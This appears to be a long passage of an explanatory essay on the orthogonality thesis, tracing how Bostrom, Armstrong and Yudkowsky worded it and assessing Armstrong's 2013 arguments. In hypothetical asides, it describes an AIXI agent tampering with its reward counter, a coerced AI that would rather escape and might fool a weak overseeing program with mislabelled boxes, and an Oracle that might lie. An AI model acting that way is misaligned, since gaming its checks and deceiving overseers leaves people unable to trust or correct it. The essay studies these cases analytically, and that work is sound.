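Armstrong did not defend Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals can vary freely. He thought such variation might be hard even to define for an agent that changes over time. He instead interpreted the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, and then narrowed it to highly intelligent agents, since an agent can always be made stupider. This step fits poorly with Bostrom's point about memory, because an agent that loses enough memory may also lose its complicated goal. But Armstrong did not need the step, since his final wording covers only high-intelligence agents. He claimed that these agents "can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from the goals he had excluded.

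This version leaves open how an agent gets from one level of intelligence to another. A simple paperclip-making machine and a superintelligent one might both be possible, even if the first could not become the second without its goal changing. Armstrong discussed self-improvement separately, when he considered the AIs that people might build.

Armstrong's thesis covers fewer goals than Bostrom's, but it claims more about each of them. By "can exist" he meant that such agents could exist in the physical universe, not only that their description contains no contradiction. He argued for this stronger claim and also asked whether humans could build them. If a physicist proved that any intelligent paperclip maximizer would need a computer larger than the universe, that would refute Armstrong's claim about physical existence, but a paperclip maximizer would still be logically possible, as Bostrom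 had said.

Armstrong did not think he could prove the whole thesis for AIs that humans could build, though he thought his arguments made it more likely. He therefore defended a "still weaker thesis", that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He still excluded the same two kinds of goal. He applied this thesis first to human-level AIs and then to superintelligent ones, in each case assuming that humans could build them. He thought it still had nearly all the practical implications of the original.

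According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the most natural reading of "extremely little constraint" is that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any goal. Armstrong's word "could" counts against that reading, because it concerns what is possible. A country's laws may put very little constraint on baby names, for example, but a baby there is still much more likely to be called Emma than Teapot. Still, a reader could easily miss this distinction, and Armstrong did not say how many goals could be impossible before the constraint no longer counted as "extremely little".

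In describing an opposing view, he wrote that the thesis would be false if there were "large categories of goals" that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. He could presumably accept a few scattered exceptions, such as one very odd goal that no AI could have, but not an exception covering every goal about the outside world.

### The wording in *Superintelligence*

When Bostrom revised his 2012 text for *Superintelligence* (2014), he stopped calling the exceptions weak and wrote that "some qualifications could be added to this picture". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* quotes the old and new passages together. Cannon had criticized the word "weak" after the 2012 paper, but that does not show his criticism led Bostrom to remove it.

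Bostrom also revised the point about memory. In 2012, he said that complex motivations take up memory, then mentioned the processing power an agent needs to act on its goals. In the book, he said that integrating a goal with an agent's decisions takes memory, processing power and perhaps intelligence. This makes the connection between the two exceptions clearer. A simple mind may be unable to have a complicated goal because it cannot use that goal to make decisions.

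In the book, Bostrom shortened the thesis. It now began "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal" and no longer mentioned axes along which agents can freely vary. Armstrong had declined to defend free variation a year earlier. Bostrom kept "more or less" and "in principle", so the thesis is still about logical possibility. In this passage he did not adopt Armstrong's general exclusion of goals about the agent's own intelligence, and mentioned only the urgent desire to be stupid.

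In 2012 Bostrom wrote that the exceptions "should not obscure the main idea". In the book he wrote more firmly that they "must not be allowed to obscure the basic point", which he described as the "independence of intelligence and motivation". He had already used the word "independence" elsewhere in the 2012 paper, so the claim was not new. But placing the word directly before the thesis makes it easier to misread the thesis as a statistical claim.

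In another passage, which the blog Afflictor reprinted, Bostrom wrote that there is "nothing paradoxical" about an AI whose only final goal is to count grains of sand. In 2012 he had said that one can "easily conceive" of such an AI. The later wording fits the thesis better, because whether something is logically possible depends on whether it involves a contradiction, not on how easily people can imagine it.

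Bostrom still thought it would be easier to give an AI simple goals, and he now gave a reason: a program can count digits of pi much more easily than it can reliably measure human flourishing or global justice.

### Yudkowsky's "compact" goals

In 2016 Yudkowsky made the case for worrying about unfriendly AI in four points and asked which of them Bryan Caplan denied. The first, as Caplan quoted it, was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky now divided into several statements. He wrote that intelligence can be directed toward "any compact goal", that reasoning about means can serve "a free choice of end", that AIs are not automatically nice, and that "moral internalism is false".

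A compact goal is presumably one with a short description. Making as many paperclips as possible is compact, but human welfare may not be, and Yudkowsky had argued that human values are complex. Read strictly, "compact" might therefore exclude the goals he most wanted an AI to have, which would be strange because he also uses the thesis to argue that people could build a nice AI. But a short description can refer to something complicated, as "obey the laws of France" does, so a compact goal might still direct an AI toward what people value.

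Bostrom had argued that his thesis could be true even if moral internalism is true and nobody can fully understand the moral facts without being motivated by them. Yudkowsky's 2016 version of the thesis includes the denial of moral internalism, so a proof of internalism would refute his version but not necessarily Bostrom's. On his reference page, Yudkowsky more carefully says that the thesis conflicts with some forms of internalism, chiefly the universalist one.

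Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other statements too "jargony" to judge and assumed they all meant roughly the same thing. The statements differ, because AIs could fail to be nice even if many goals were impossible for them.

Caplan thought Yudkowsky's conclusion required a different first point, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this claim about probability plausible, but only because many governments would create un-nice AIs on purpose. He was no more afraid of such AIs than of the un-nice governments that already exist.

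Yudkowsky replied in the comments on 30 March. On another point, how quickly AIs might improve, he agreed that "only probabilities matter". He then asked why Caplan was not worried by his own new first point. He asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer would be harmless even if it was smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter, or that only governments were likely to make one. He did not argue that the orthogonality thesis already implied Caplan's version.

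### The strong version

Yudkowsky's reference page first appeared on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. The weak version of the thesis on that page is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips effectively, because that goal is tractable. A goal is tractable if an intelligent agent could work out how to achieve it with a feasible amount of computation. The strong version adds that the agent that makes paperclips need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient".

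He explained the difference by returning to the aliens who pay people, or a superintelligent version of those people, to bring about some outcome. If the strong version is true, an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake can be at least as good at achieving it as one that is paid. The strong version would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximizer needed a mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that defect made it a worse planner than a superintelligence working for pay.

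This comparison also shows which goals Yudkowsky left out of the thesis. SHA-512 is a procedure that turns any data into a random-looking string of 512 bits. If aliens paid people to make the SHA-512 result for the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible, nobody would know how to do it. Nor could people make the number of apples on a table both even and odd in return for payment. Yudkowsky did not expect an agent that wanted these things for their own sake to do any better.

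"Tractable" and "compact" set different limits. The SHA-512 goal is compact enough to fit in one sentence, but it isn't tractable because nobody can pursue it effectively. A list of a million parcels and their addresses is very long, yet delivering them is tractable because it mostly takes time and vans. Armstrong's restrictions differ from both. He allowed the goal of disproving modus ponens because an agent could try to achieve it, while Yudkowsky asked how well an agent could succeed.

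The desire to be stupid is less of a problem for the strong version, which does not require an agent to stay intelligent. If aliens paid a brilliant person to become stupid, the person could probably do it, and so could an agent that wanted to be stupid for its own sake.

Yudkowsky made an exception for goals that specify how or why an agent must pursue them. One example is the goal of making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake would fail to meet that goal, however many it made.

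Yudkowsky also wanted the strong version to cover an agent's efforts to keep its goal. Suppose agents could easily keep wanting to be nice to all sapient life but had special difficulty keeping any other goal. Someone could try to save the thesis by calling every other goal intractable. Yudkowsky ruled out this defense in advance because he meant the thesis to be true in practice, not just by definition. The strong version therefore covers part of what Armstrong set aside when he stopped short of claiming that intelligence and goals can vary freely.

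In the strong version, Yudkowsky claimed only that at least one possible agent could pursue a given goal, not that every kind of AI can have every kind of goal. He gave the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Adapting it to care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world would not be easy. In his notes on the page, he also separated the strong version from the claim that people have at least one practical way to build an advanced AI with a goal of their choosing.

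An earlier wording of the page referred to extra difficulty in "creating" an intelligent agent, which sounds like a claim about engineering. The later wording refers to difficulty in "the existence of" the agent, which is closer to the rest of the page, where Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs.

Christiano asked in the comments whether an "arbitrarily intelligent" agent had to be efficient, or could use a very crude search on an enormous computer. He thought requiring efficiency was more sensible, but said that being 99% confident of the thesis on that reading would be "clearly crazy". Yudkowsky, who had given that figure, suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally advanced technology.

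Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, under which the gap in efficiency shrinks toward zero as the agents become more sophisticated. He considered 99% confidence much too high even if the paperclip maximizer needed to be only 50% as efficient, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". He pointed out that the thesis has to hold for goals besides paperclips. He thought it was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, which would be bad news for anyone trying to build a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky's test is easier to pass than his own definition of the strong version, because an agent that loses 5% of its efficiency does face some extra difficulty.

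Anton Geraschenko (2016) complained about these shifting standards in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment posted on Arbital in January. He worried that people could read the thesis as "true-but-useless" when defending it and as "useful-but-implausible" when applying it, without noticing the change. One of his test cases was an agent that tries to maximize phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Armstrong's version seems to allow this agent, since an agent can have a goal it will never achieve. Yudkowsky's versions do not cover it, because nobody could make phlogiston for any amount of money.

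| Version | Date | Kind of possibility | Goals excluded or limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | 2012 | Logical possibility, with no claim that building the agent would be easy | Complex goals in very simple minds; goals an agent cannot use in its decisions; an urgent desire to be stupid, which may not last alongside high intelligence |
| Armstrong, "can exist" | 2013 | Existence in theory and in the physical universe | Goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence; goals too complex to use |
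| Armstrong, "extremely little constraint" | 2013 | Humans could build the agent, if they can build such AIs at all | The same two kinds, and possibly a few others |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Possibility "in principle" | The same three limits as in 2012, no longer called weak |
| Yudkowsky, in his list for Caplan | 2016 | Intelligence "can be directed" toward the goal | Goals that are not compact |
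| Yudkowsky, weak version | About 2017 | Existence somewhere in the space of possible designs | Intractable or self-contradictory goals |
| Yudkowsky, strong version | About 2017 | Existence with no difficulty beyond that of the goal | Intractable or self-contradictory goals; goals that specify the agent's methods or reasons |

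## How did Armstrong defend the thesis, and do his arguments succeed?

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tried to supply the direct arguments that Bostrom's paper mostly lacked. He considered agents that could exist in theory, then human-level AIs that people could build, and finally superhuman ones.

### Why Armstrong set moral philosophy aside

Armstrong acknowledged that the thesis is related to moral realism but chose not to discuss what philosophers have written about it. They disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He regarded his own question, which motivations people could program into an AI, as mainly empirical. He also hoped that starting with machines might help the philosophers. He wrote that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and asked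 whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

Armstrong also had a tactical reason. In the comments on his 2012 draft, he said that philosophers become defensive when someone criticizes moral realism. He wanted to let them keep believing that all rational beings are moral, while getting them to worry that an efficient AI might not be rational. Another commenter asked whether moral realists wouldn't notice the conflict anyway. The published paper mentions moral realism mainly to explain why he leaves it out.

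Armstrong thought the thesis needed defending because it was surprisingly common to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He gave the example of András Kornai, who had based an account of AI morality on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that acting requires, and must therefore claim a right to them. To be consistent, that person has to grant every other agent the same right. Gewirth called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Armstrong's other main example was Mark Waser, who had argued that certain moralities are attractors. An AI that starts with a few mild constraints would tend toward one of them, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. (Armstrong also cited online criticism by the philosopher John Danaher.)

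Armstrong tried to show that anyone who thinks all superintelligences become moral must also believe many other implausible things. He did not look for a mistake in Gewirth's or Waser's reasoning.

### AIXI, an agent that works with any reward

Armstrong began with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a number called a reward from its surroundings. Its only aim is to collect as much reward as possible.

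To choose an action, AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has received so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. For each plan, it then works out the total reward that each program would produce, multiplies this by the program's weight, and adds up the results:

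score of a plan = sum over all remaining programs of 2^(−L) × total future reward

AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest score, then repeats the whole calculation on the next turn.

For example, if only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI in effect gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. Going left would bring a reward of 5 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is, for an average of 4. Going right would bring 3 if the shorter program is correct and 10 if the longer one is, for an average of 4.4, so AIXI goes right.

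None of these steps depends on what earns the reward. An engineer could connect the reward to a machine that counts paperclips or one that counts hungry people who have been fed, and AIXI would do the same kind of calculation. Armstrong concluded that the thesis seems true in this "extreme theoretical case".

No computer could run AIXI, because it has to consider infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce a result. Armstrong mentioned versions that a computer could run in principle, such as AIXItl, but these still need impractically large amounts of computing power. He also imagined a supercomputer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to predict the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe.

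AIXI is a less convincing example than it looks, because a reward signal is not the same as a goal. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter would tamper with the counter if it could, just like an AI that scores its plans by what a counter will show. An AIXI connected to the meal counter would do the same. Arguably, both AIXIs have the same final goal, high reward, and making paperclips and feeding people are only instrumental goals.

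Armstrong wrote in a draft that AIXI works with any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI can maximize only a reward it receives through its senses. The commenter also said that AIXI is the best possible agent only under special conditions. For example, it must be entirely separate from the world it acts on, and its assumptions about which worlds are likely must be right.

Armstrong told the commenter he would see what he could rescue. In the published text, he wrote "reward signal" instead and limited the argument to goals that someone can measure. He added in a footnote that he would ignore the difficulties of measuring a goal. The revision makes his description of AIXI more accurate but weakens the argument, because the thesis is about what an agent ultimately wants.

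The supercomputer outside the universe is a better example. It predicts what will happen to the world, so the agent can use it to find the action that would lead to the most paperclips, rather than the highest reading on a counter. Somebody would still have to define a paperclip in terms the supercomputer could apply to its predictions. That seems to be a difficulty in specifying the goal, not a reason to think an excellent predictor could serve only some goals.

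### The ideal designer and the list for doubters

Neither AIXI nor the supercomputer could exist in our world, so Armstrong needed to connect them to machines that could. He imagined giving an AIXI-like agent with some goal G the job of designing an AI that could exist here and would achieve G. The agent is vastly intelligent, so it would design the most effective AI possible. Armstrong argued that the agent itself doesn't need to be possible, because if it can succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it designs can exist.

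This is true, but it leaves open whether such an agent is physically possible. Even a designer with unlimited intelligence could not build a perpetual motion machine, because the laws of physics rule it out. If they also rule out a mind that is both brilliant and devoted to paperclips, the designer could not build that either. The argument shows that a lack of human ingenuity is no reason to think an agent cannot exist, but it needs to prove that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is physically possible, and it does not.

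Armstrong then turned the question around and asked what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. There would have to be a goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- An ideal designer with goal G would fail to produce one.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
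- A human society with great resources that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
- Alien societies would fail in the same way.
- No training by rewards could produce an efficient AI with goal G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one either.

He called these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he admitted that the later ones all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. Physicists accept a similar list about perpetual motion machines, which no society, alien or evolutionary process could ever produce. The length of that list doesn't trouble them, because a law of physics rules the machines out. Armstrong's list does show that someone who denies that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist needs a reason of this kind too.

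Armstrong thought the fourth claim, about a society that badly wants to achieve G, ran "counter to everything we know about human nature". People will work hard for almost any purpose if they have a strong enough reason. In a footnote he suggested that a powerful and truthful being might promise people great rewards for designing an algorithm with goal G and threaten to destroy them all if they failed.

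That example shows how flexibly people can plan, but not that they could have any final goal. A threatened society would be pursuing an instrumental goal, like the people whom Yudkowsky's alien pays for paperclips. So someone who denies the thesis can agree that such a society would make plenty of paperclips, and still doubt that an intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake. Contrary to what Armstrong wrote, the fourth claim follows from the first only if "badly wanted" means that the society has G as its final goal. On that reading, it is much less obvious that human nature supports him. As a commenter on the draft pointed out, human societies would accept very few goals as long-term aims.

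Another commenter pointed out that the list makes the denial seem bolder than it is. Claiming that there is at least one goal an agent cannot have is much safer than claiming this about any particular goal. If there were 1,000 goals, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being impossible, the chance that at least one was impossible would be 63%. But the thesis covers "more or less any" goal, so to refute it a critic has to show that many goals are impossible, not just a few.

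### Human-level AIs with unusual goals

Armstrong next assumed that people could build human-level AIs and asked which goals people could give them. He considered programs with a separate utility function too easy a case, so he looked for arguments that would also cover AIs more like brains or evolved programs.

Armstrong started with the range of human motives. He argued that if people can build a human-level AI, they can probably build one with any goal a human has ever had. The most direct method is whole brain emulation, which makes a digital copy of a particular person's mind. The people copied could include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and the many who once enjoyed watching executions.

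This argument works well for goals that people have for their own sake, but the range of those goals may be narrower than Armstrong's list suggests. One commenter on the draft objected that some serial killers dislike their compulsion. Armstrong replied that he was only arguing that such goals exist, so it did not matter if some people were bad examples. Another commenter suggested that people's different projects might all be ways of seeking pleasure. People who try heroin, for instance, risk ending up with the same overriding desire, however different their lives were before. That seems too simple to explain all human motives, since a soldier who dies to save his friends does not expect to enjoy the result. But it shows that people who do different things need not have different final goals.

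As far as anyone knows, no human has ever cared only about paperclips. To go beyond human goals, Armstrong suggested rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behavior, or running whole societies of fast AIs under different evolutionary pressures. He also suggested editing an AI's goals directly. People could copy a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries but never meets the people he saves, then replace the copy's goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". Armstrong presumably chose this worker because he already cares about something abstract. Armstrong called the idea more speculative than copying a person, and it is, because the worker's concern for lives might be spread across his memories, sympathies and habits, with no single part to replace.

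Armstrong's most inventive suggestion starts from the fact that people have far more varied instrumental goals than final ones. They fill in forms, walk dogs, assemble cars and bomb villages, often for what they get in return. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything the gunman wants, while remaining just as intelligent. Armstrong proposed combining the gunman and the victim in one AI. The gunman could be a simple program that measures progress toward goal G and punishes or erases the victim if progress is too slow. The victim would be a human-level AI that wants above all to survive.

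The combined AI would pass Armstrong's rough test for having a goal, because it would keep producing paperclips wherever it started, as long as the gunman could measure them correctly. But the victim would still rather escape than make paperclips, and it is much more intelligent than the gunman program. It might pile up cardboard boxes labeled "paperclips" if that satisfied the program. Armstrong wrote that a humanlike victim would quickly adopt the gunman's goal as its own, as hostages do in Stockholm syndrome, and the gunman would then be unnecessary. Making paperclips would then be a final goal, but only in an AI whose motives can change in this way.

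He also thought people could combine AIs that have different goals, if the AIs had some way to negotiate a joint goal. Or they could build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. These two methods are more powerful together than Armstrong pointed out. Take one AI that values paperclips and human lives equally and another that values only lives. Now combine the first AI with an anti-agent of the second, and give them equal influence. The lives cancel out:

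(paperclips + lives) − lives = paperclips

Only the paperclips matter to the combined AI, although each of the original two also had other concerns. But this works exactly only if the AIs have numerical utility functions, which Armstrong had decided not to assume at this stage. Two humanlike AIs with opposite views about saving lives might spend most of their time getting in each other's way. Armstrong thought committees of two could work very well, especially with an automatic penalty for disagreement, but he had no example of a committee like this one.

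Armstrong concluded that people could "nearly certainly" build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand. His methods make a very wide range of goals plausible, but "nearly certainly" is too strong, because copying people provides only human goals and his methods for producing other goals are mostly untried sketches.

### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong distinguished two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman AIs. Incompleteness means there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Convergence means all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of current human motives.

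If every superintelligence ended up wanting either knowledge or human happiness, convergence and incompleteness would both be true. If superintelligences could have any goal except those about the physical world, only incompleteness would be true, because they could still have an enormous variety of goals about mathematics or imaginary worlds. Either claim would refute the orthogonality thesis, but the critics Armstrong had in mind usually believed in convergence.

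Armstrong's first argument against convergence is about wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. He quoted an online commentator, Paul Crowley, who had asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. These examples help show that the word "rational" may make convergence seem more likely than it is, but they prove little else, since a chess program lacks general intelligence and has no information about hunger.

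Armstrong's main argument is that designers would resist convergence. Anyone who builds a superintelligence has goals, and they are less likely to achieve them if the machine ends up with different ones. If they suspected that superintelligences tend to become moral, and their own goals were immoral, they would do everything they could to prevent it. For convergence to hold, nearly all designers would have to fail, including those who saw it coming, and so would an AI that was improving itself and trying to keep its goal.

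But wanting to pass on a goal is not enough to succeed. Many devout parents try hard to raise their children in their faith, knowing the children may lose it, and still fail. Designers who are much less intelligent than their machine could have the same problem. Armstrong answered this well by asking why failure should lead to convergence. Children who leave their parents' religion do not all join the same new one. If designers cannot give an AI the goal they want, accidents and faulty programming might widen the range of goals it could end up with.

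Someone who believes in convergence therefore has to explain why all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. Gewirth and Waser had each offered an explanation, but Armstrong chose not to examine either, which leaves a gap in his argument. If either explanation is right, it answers his question about why failure would lead to convergence.

A commenter on the draft suggested another explanation. An AI might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and this ability might also reliably lead it to decide that one particular goal is right. Humans can use philosophy both to improve how they make decisions and to question their goals, while simple programs do neither, so the same ability might be responsible for both. The commenter thought that a great philosopher might reject most goals as arbitrary.

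Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked whether it would sound as convincing if the commenter had said "mathematical ability". He also argued that philosophers have made progress on how to pursue a goal but not on how to choose a better one. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that knows it wants paperclips does not make more of them by worrying that paperclips are arbitrary. Humans may ask what their goals should be partly because they don't clearly know what their goals already are.

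These are good reasons to doubt the suggestion, but it still reveals a weakness in Armstrong's method. His list of what convergence requires makes convergence look improbable partly because the list is long. If five unrelated things each had a 20% chance of being true, the chance of all five would be about 1 in 3,000. But if one fact about intelligence would make all five true, all five together would be at least as likely as that fact. The commenter said that philosophical ability could explain many of the items on Armstrong's final list, and that reading the paper had hardly changed his estimate of how likely convergence was. Armstrong eventually granted that the argument provided "some small evidence" and said he would consider including it in the paper, but it does not appear in the published version.

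Armstrong gave much more attention to convergence than to incompleteness, even though incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, he spends the rest of his paper arguing only against convergence, which is a much stronger claim than a critic needs. This is not quite fair, because Armstrong wrote that his argument also works against incompleteness, though "in a weaker fashion", since it is more plausible that some types of goal are out of reach.

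One commenter on the draft described how incompleteness might arise. A superintelligence would probably consist of many parts some distance apart. If a message between them takes a thousandth of a second and each part performs a billion steps a second, a part completes a million steps before the message arrives. The parts would have to cooperate while acting largely on their own. The commenter suggested that only some systems of values would allow such cooperation, and that human morality is our solution to the same problem. But rules that help the parts of a machine work together need not protect anyone outside it, just as gang members can be loyal to one another and rob everyone else. A paperclip maximizer whose parts all share the goal of making paperclips would also seem to have fewer reasons for internal conflict than a human society.

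Another commenter proposed a weaker denial of the thesis, that a superintelligence could have almost any goal but most goals would be unstable. The slightest change would then send the AI drifting toward the right values, so a bad superintelligence would exist only if somebody deliberately built it and kept it from changing. Armstrong's argument about determined designers does not answer this, because the commenter already allowed for such designers. His question about accidents is more relevant, since the commenter also needs to explain why small changes would all lead in the same direction.

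### An Oracle and an agent that asks it questions

An Oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about the consequences of possible decisions. Armstrong argued that if people could build an Oracle, they could also build a superintelligence with almost any goal. They would only need to connect the Oracle to a human-level AI with that goal. The human-level AI would think of possible actions, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and choose the one that best achieved the goal. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal.

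So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that people could never build an Oracle. Armstrong found this hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. If the thesis is false, only AIs with certain goals can have this general skill, and they would lose it if their goals changed.

The combined system would sometimes plan worse than a true superintelligence, because the human-level AI has to think of the options. A plan for a paperclip factory that involves 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10^30 versions, and asking the Oracle about all of them would take around 40 trillion years, even at a billion questions a second. The AI could instead ask the Oracle to propose the best plan, but the Oracle would then be searching for ways to achieve G, which a critic might say a superintelligence with good values would refuse to do.

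This limits the argument but does not defeat it. An investor who could find out next week's price of every share would soon be very rich, even if they were no better than other people at thinking of investments. A human-level AI with an Oracle would have this kind of advantage in everything it did.

Someone who believes in convergence could also say that an Oracle is less natural than Armstrong makes it sound. On that view, a superintelligence would care what people do with its answers, so it might lie to a paperclip maximizer or say nothing. It could still be excellent at predicting the future, but it could not be a superintelligence that tells the truth to everyone. This is more reasonable than claiming that a change of goals would destroy an AI's ability to predict. But it assumes that every superintelligence is an agent that cares about the world, and a system that only makes predictions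 might not care about anything.

Oracles might also be out of reach for reasons unrelated to morality. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that brain emulation or artificial evolution could be the most practical way to build advanced AI, and that such an AI might have motives like those of humans or other evolved creatures. People might then create humanlike superintelligences long before anyone learned how to build a pure question-answering machine.

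A commenter who said he had written a paper Armstrong cited as an example of convergence raised a different objection. He argued that if unintelligent agents kidnap an intelligent one and force it to act unethically, this does not show that intelligent agents can be unethical. The same could apply to the Oracle, which supplies the intelligence but does not choose the goal. Whether the Oracle and the human-level AI count as one agent depends on what an agent is. By Armstrong's test they do, since together they would reliably produce paperclips from many different starting points. People in the way of the factories would be in danger whether or not the two count as one agent. But the example does not help much to show that a mind that fully understands morality could still want only paperclips, because the part that wants paperclips is only as intelligent as a human.

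In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the argument that AI threatens human existence from two premises. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They suggest that the first premise is about general intelligence and the second only about instrumental intelligence, so the two cannot be combined. A reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), maintains that the original argument survives. If Armstrong's Oracle is possible, it supports the reply, because the combined system could predict how people would try to stop it and choose actions to prevent them, without ever reconsidering its goal.

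Separating planning from goals in this way might still take a lot of resources. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an argument by a blogger named Beren that a fully general system would take too many resources to be practical. A more specialized system can learn recurring patterns and reuse them. For example, an experienced taxi driver knows the best routes across a city without working them out each time, but would lose much of this advantage after moving to another city. Similarly, an AI that has practised one goal for years may be better at it than a general planner. On this view, different designs trade off efficiency against the separation of goals and intelligence to different degrees, with complete separation at one extreme.

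If Beren is right, Armstrong's choice between a general skill and one that works only for certain goals is too simple. An AI whose goal changed might lose some of its ability and have to relearn it. That would not refute Armstrong's thesis, which allows an AI with an unusual goal to be somewhat less efficient than one with a familiar goal. It would be a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's strong version, according to which pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

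Armstrong also described several ways people might oversee or steer a superintelligence so that it served a goal they had chosen, and he admitted that some might not work.

### From the draft to the published paper

Armstrong posted his draft on LessWrong in 2012 and asked for comments. He posted the final version there in March 2013, after *Analysis and Metaphysics* had accepted it for its December edition. He kept the draft's three stages but made several of its claims more cautious.

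| | 2012 draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| What AIXI can maximize | Any utility function | Any reward signal |
| The thesis for ideal agents | "Seems trivially true" | "Seems true" |
| AIs that people could build | Could have more or less any final goal | Face extremely little constraint on their final goals |
| Incompleteness | Some goals are out of reach | Large categories of goals are out of reach |
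| The "small" set of goals in convergence | Not defined | Smaller than the range of current human motives |

The change to AIXI followed a reader's correction. Another reader had asked "Small relative to what?" and pointed out that the AIs humans design will inevitably have only a tiny share of all possible goals, so convergence was trivially true as originally worded. The new definition of "small" answers that objection. The new wording of incompleteness makes the thesis easier to defend, because one unreachable goal no longer refutes it.

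Armstrong also removed a section on his "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". He had argued there that, as far as anyone knew at the time, people who could build superintelligent AIs could give them more or less any goal. He thought the range of likely goals would narrow as researchers learned more about how AIs would work and what their designers wanted. He expected the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because the likely goals would then be either those the designers wanted or particular mistakes.

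A commenter objected that a Bayesian works with probabilities, while Armstrong's statement was about what people could build. The commenter added that if Armstrong meant all goals were equally likely, he was clearly wrong. The section did confuse what is likely with what people could build. Armstrong said he would restructure it, but then left it out.

The same commenter worried about how people would use the paper. A typical AI researcher might agree that an AI could have any goal, but expect his own approach to produce a benevolent AI. If someone cited Armstrong's paper against him, he would think they had misunderstood his position. Armstrong promised a disclaimer, and the published paper has a passage for AI designers in which he describes all his arguments as theoretical.

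Armstrong also dropped a sentence about the burden of proof. In the draft, he had written that people could assume the thesis was established in the theoretical case until somebody found an impossible goal and gave strong arguments for its impossibility. Another commenter thought he did not need to establish so much. To answer people who expect a superintelligence to be good, the commenter argued, it is enough to say that nobody knows which goals go with great intelligence, and that anyone who claims to know should give a reason. On this view, by defending a thesis of his own, Armstrong had taken on a burden of proof that belonged to his opponents.

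Armstrong concluded that he had not proved the thesis for AIs that people could build, but had made it more likely. That is a fair assessment of the second and third stages. The first stage is stronger because he only had to show that such agents could exist, and nobody in the discussion named a physical law that would prevent a brilliant machine from wanting paperclips. But the ideal designer argument does not prove that there is no such law.

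Armstrong had set himself an easier test in the note above the draft, where he wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced his opponents to give positive arguments for their view instead of assuming it. People who had assumed that a superintelligence would be good can see from his lists how much they were taking for granted. But Kornai and Waser had already given positive arguments, which he did not answer.

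## Would a fully intelligent agent see what is right and want to do it?

Armstrong put moral philosophy aside, but the best-known objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from there. Bostrom had answered it only briefly. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. Truth: some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Knowledge: a superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Motivation: whoever knows them has some motivation to act on them.
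4. Priority: this motivation would prevail over the agent's other goals.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would do what is right. It could not devote itself to making paperclips unless that were the right thing to do.

The premises about knowledge, motivation and priority refute Bostrom's existence claim only if they hold for every possible superintelligence. If nine superintelligences out of ten acted on the moral truths they knew, the tenth could still be a paperclip maximizer. That would be reassuring to anyone worried about a real machine, but it wouldn't refute the weak version of the thesis.

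### Danaher's reconstruction

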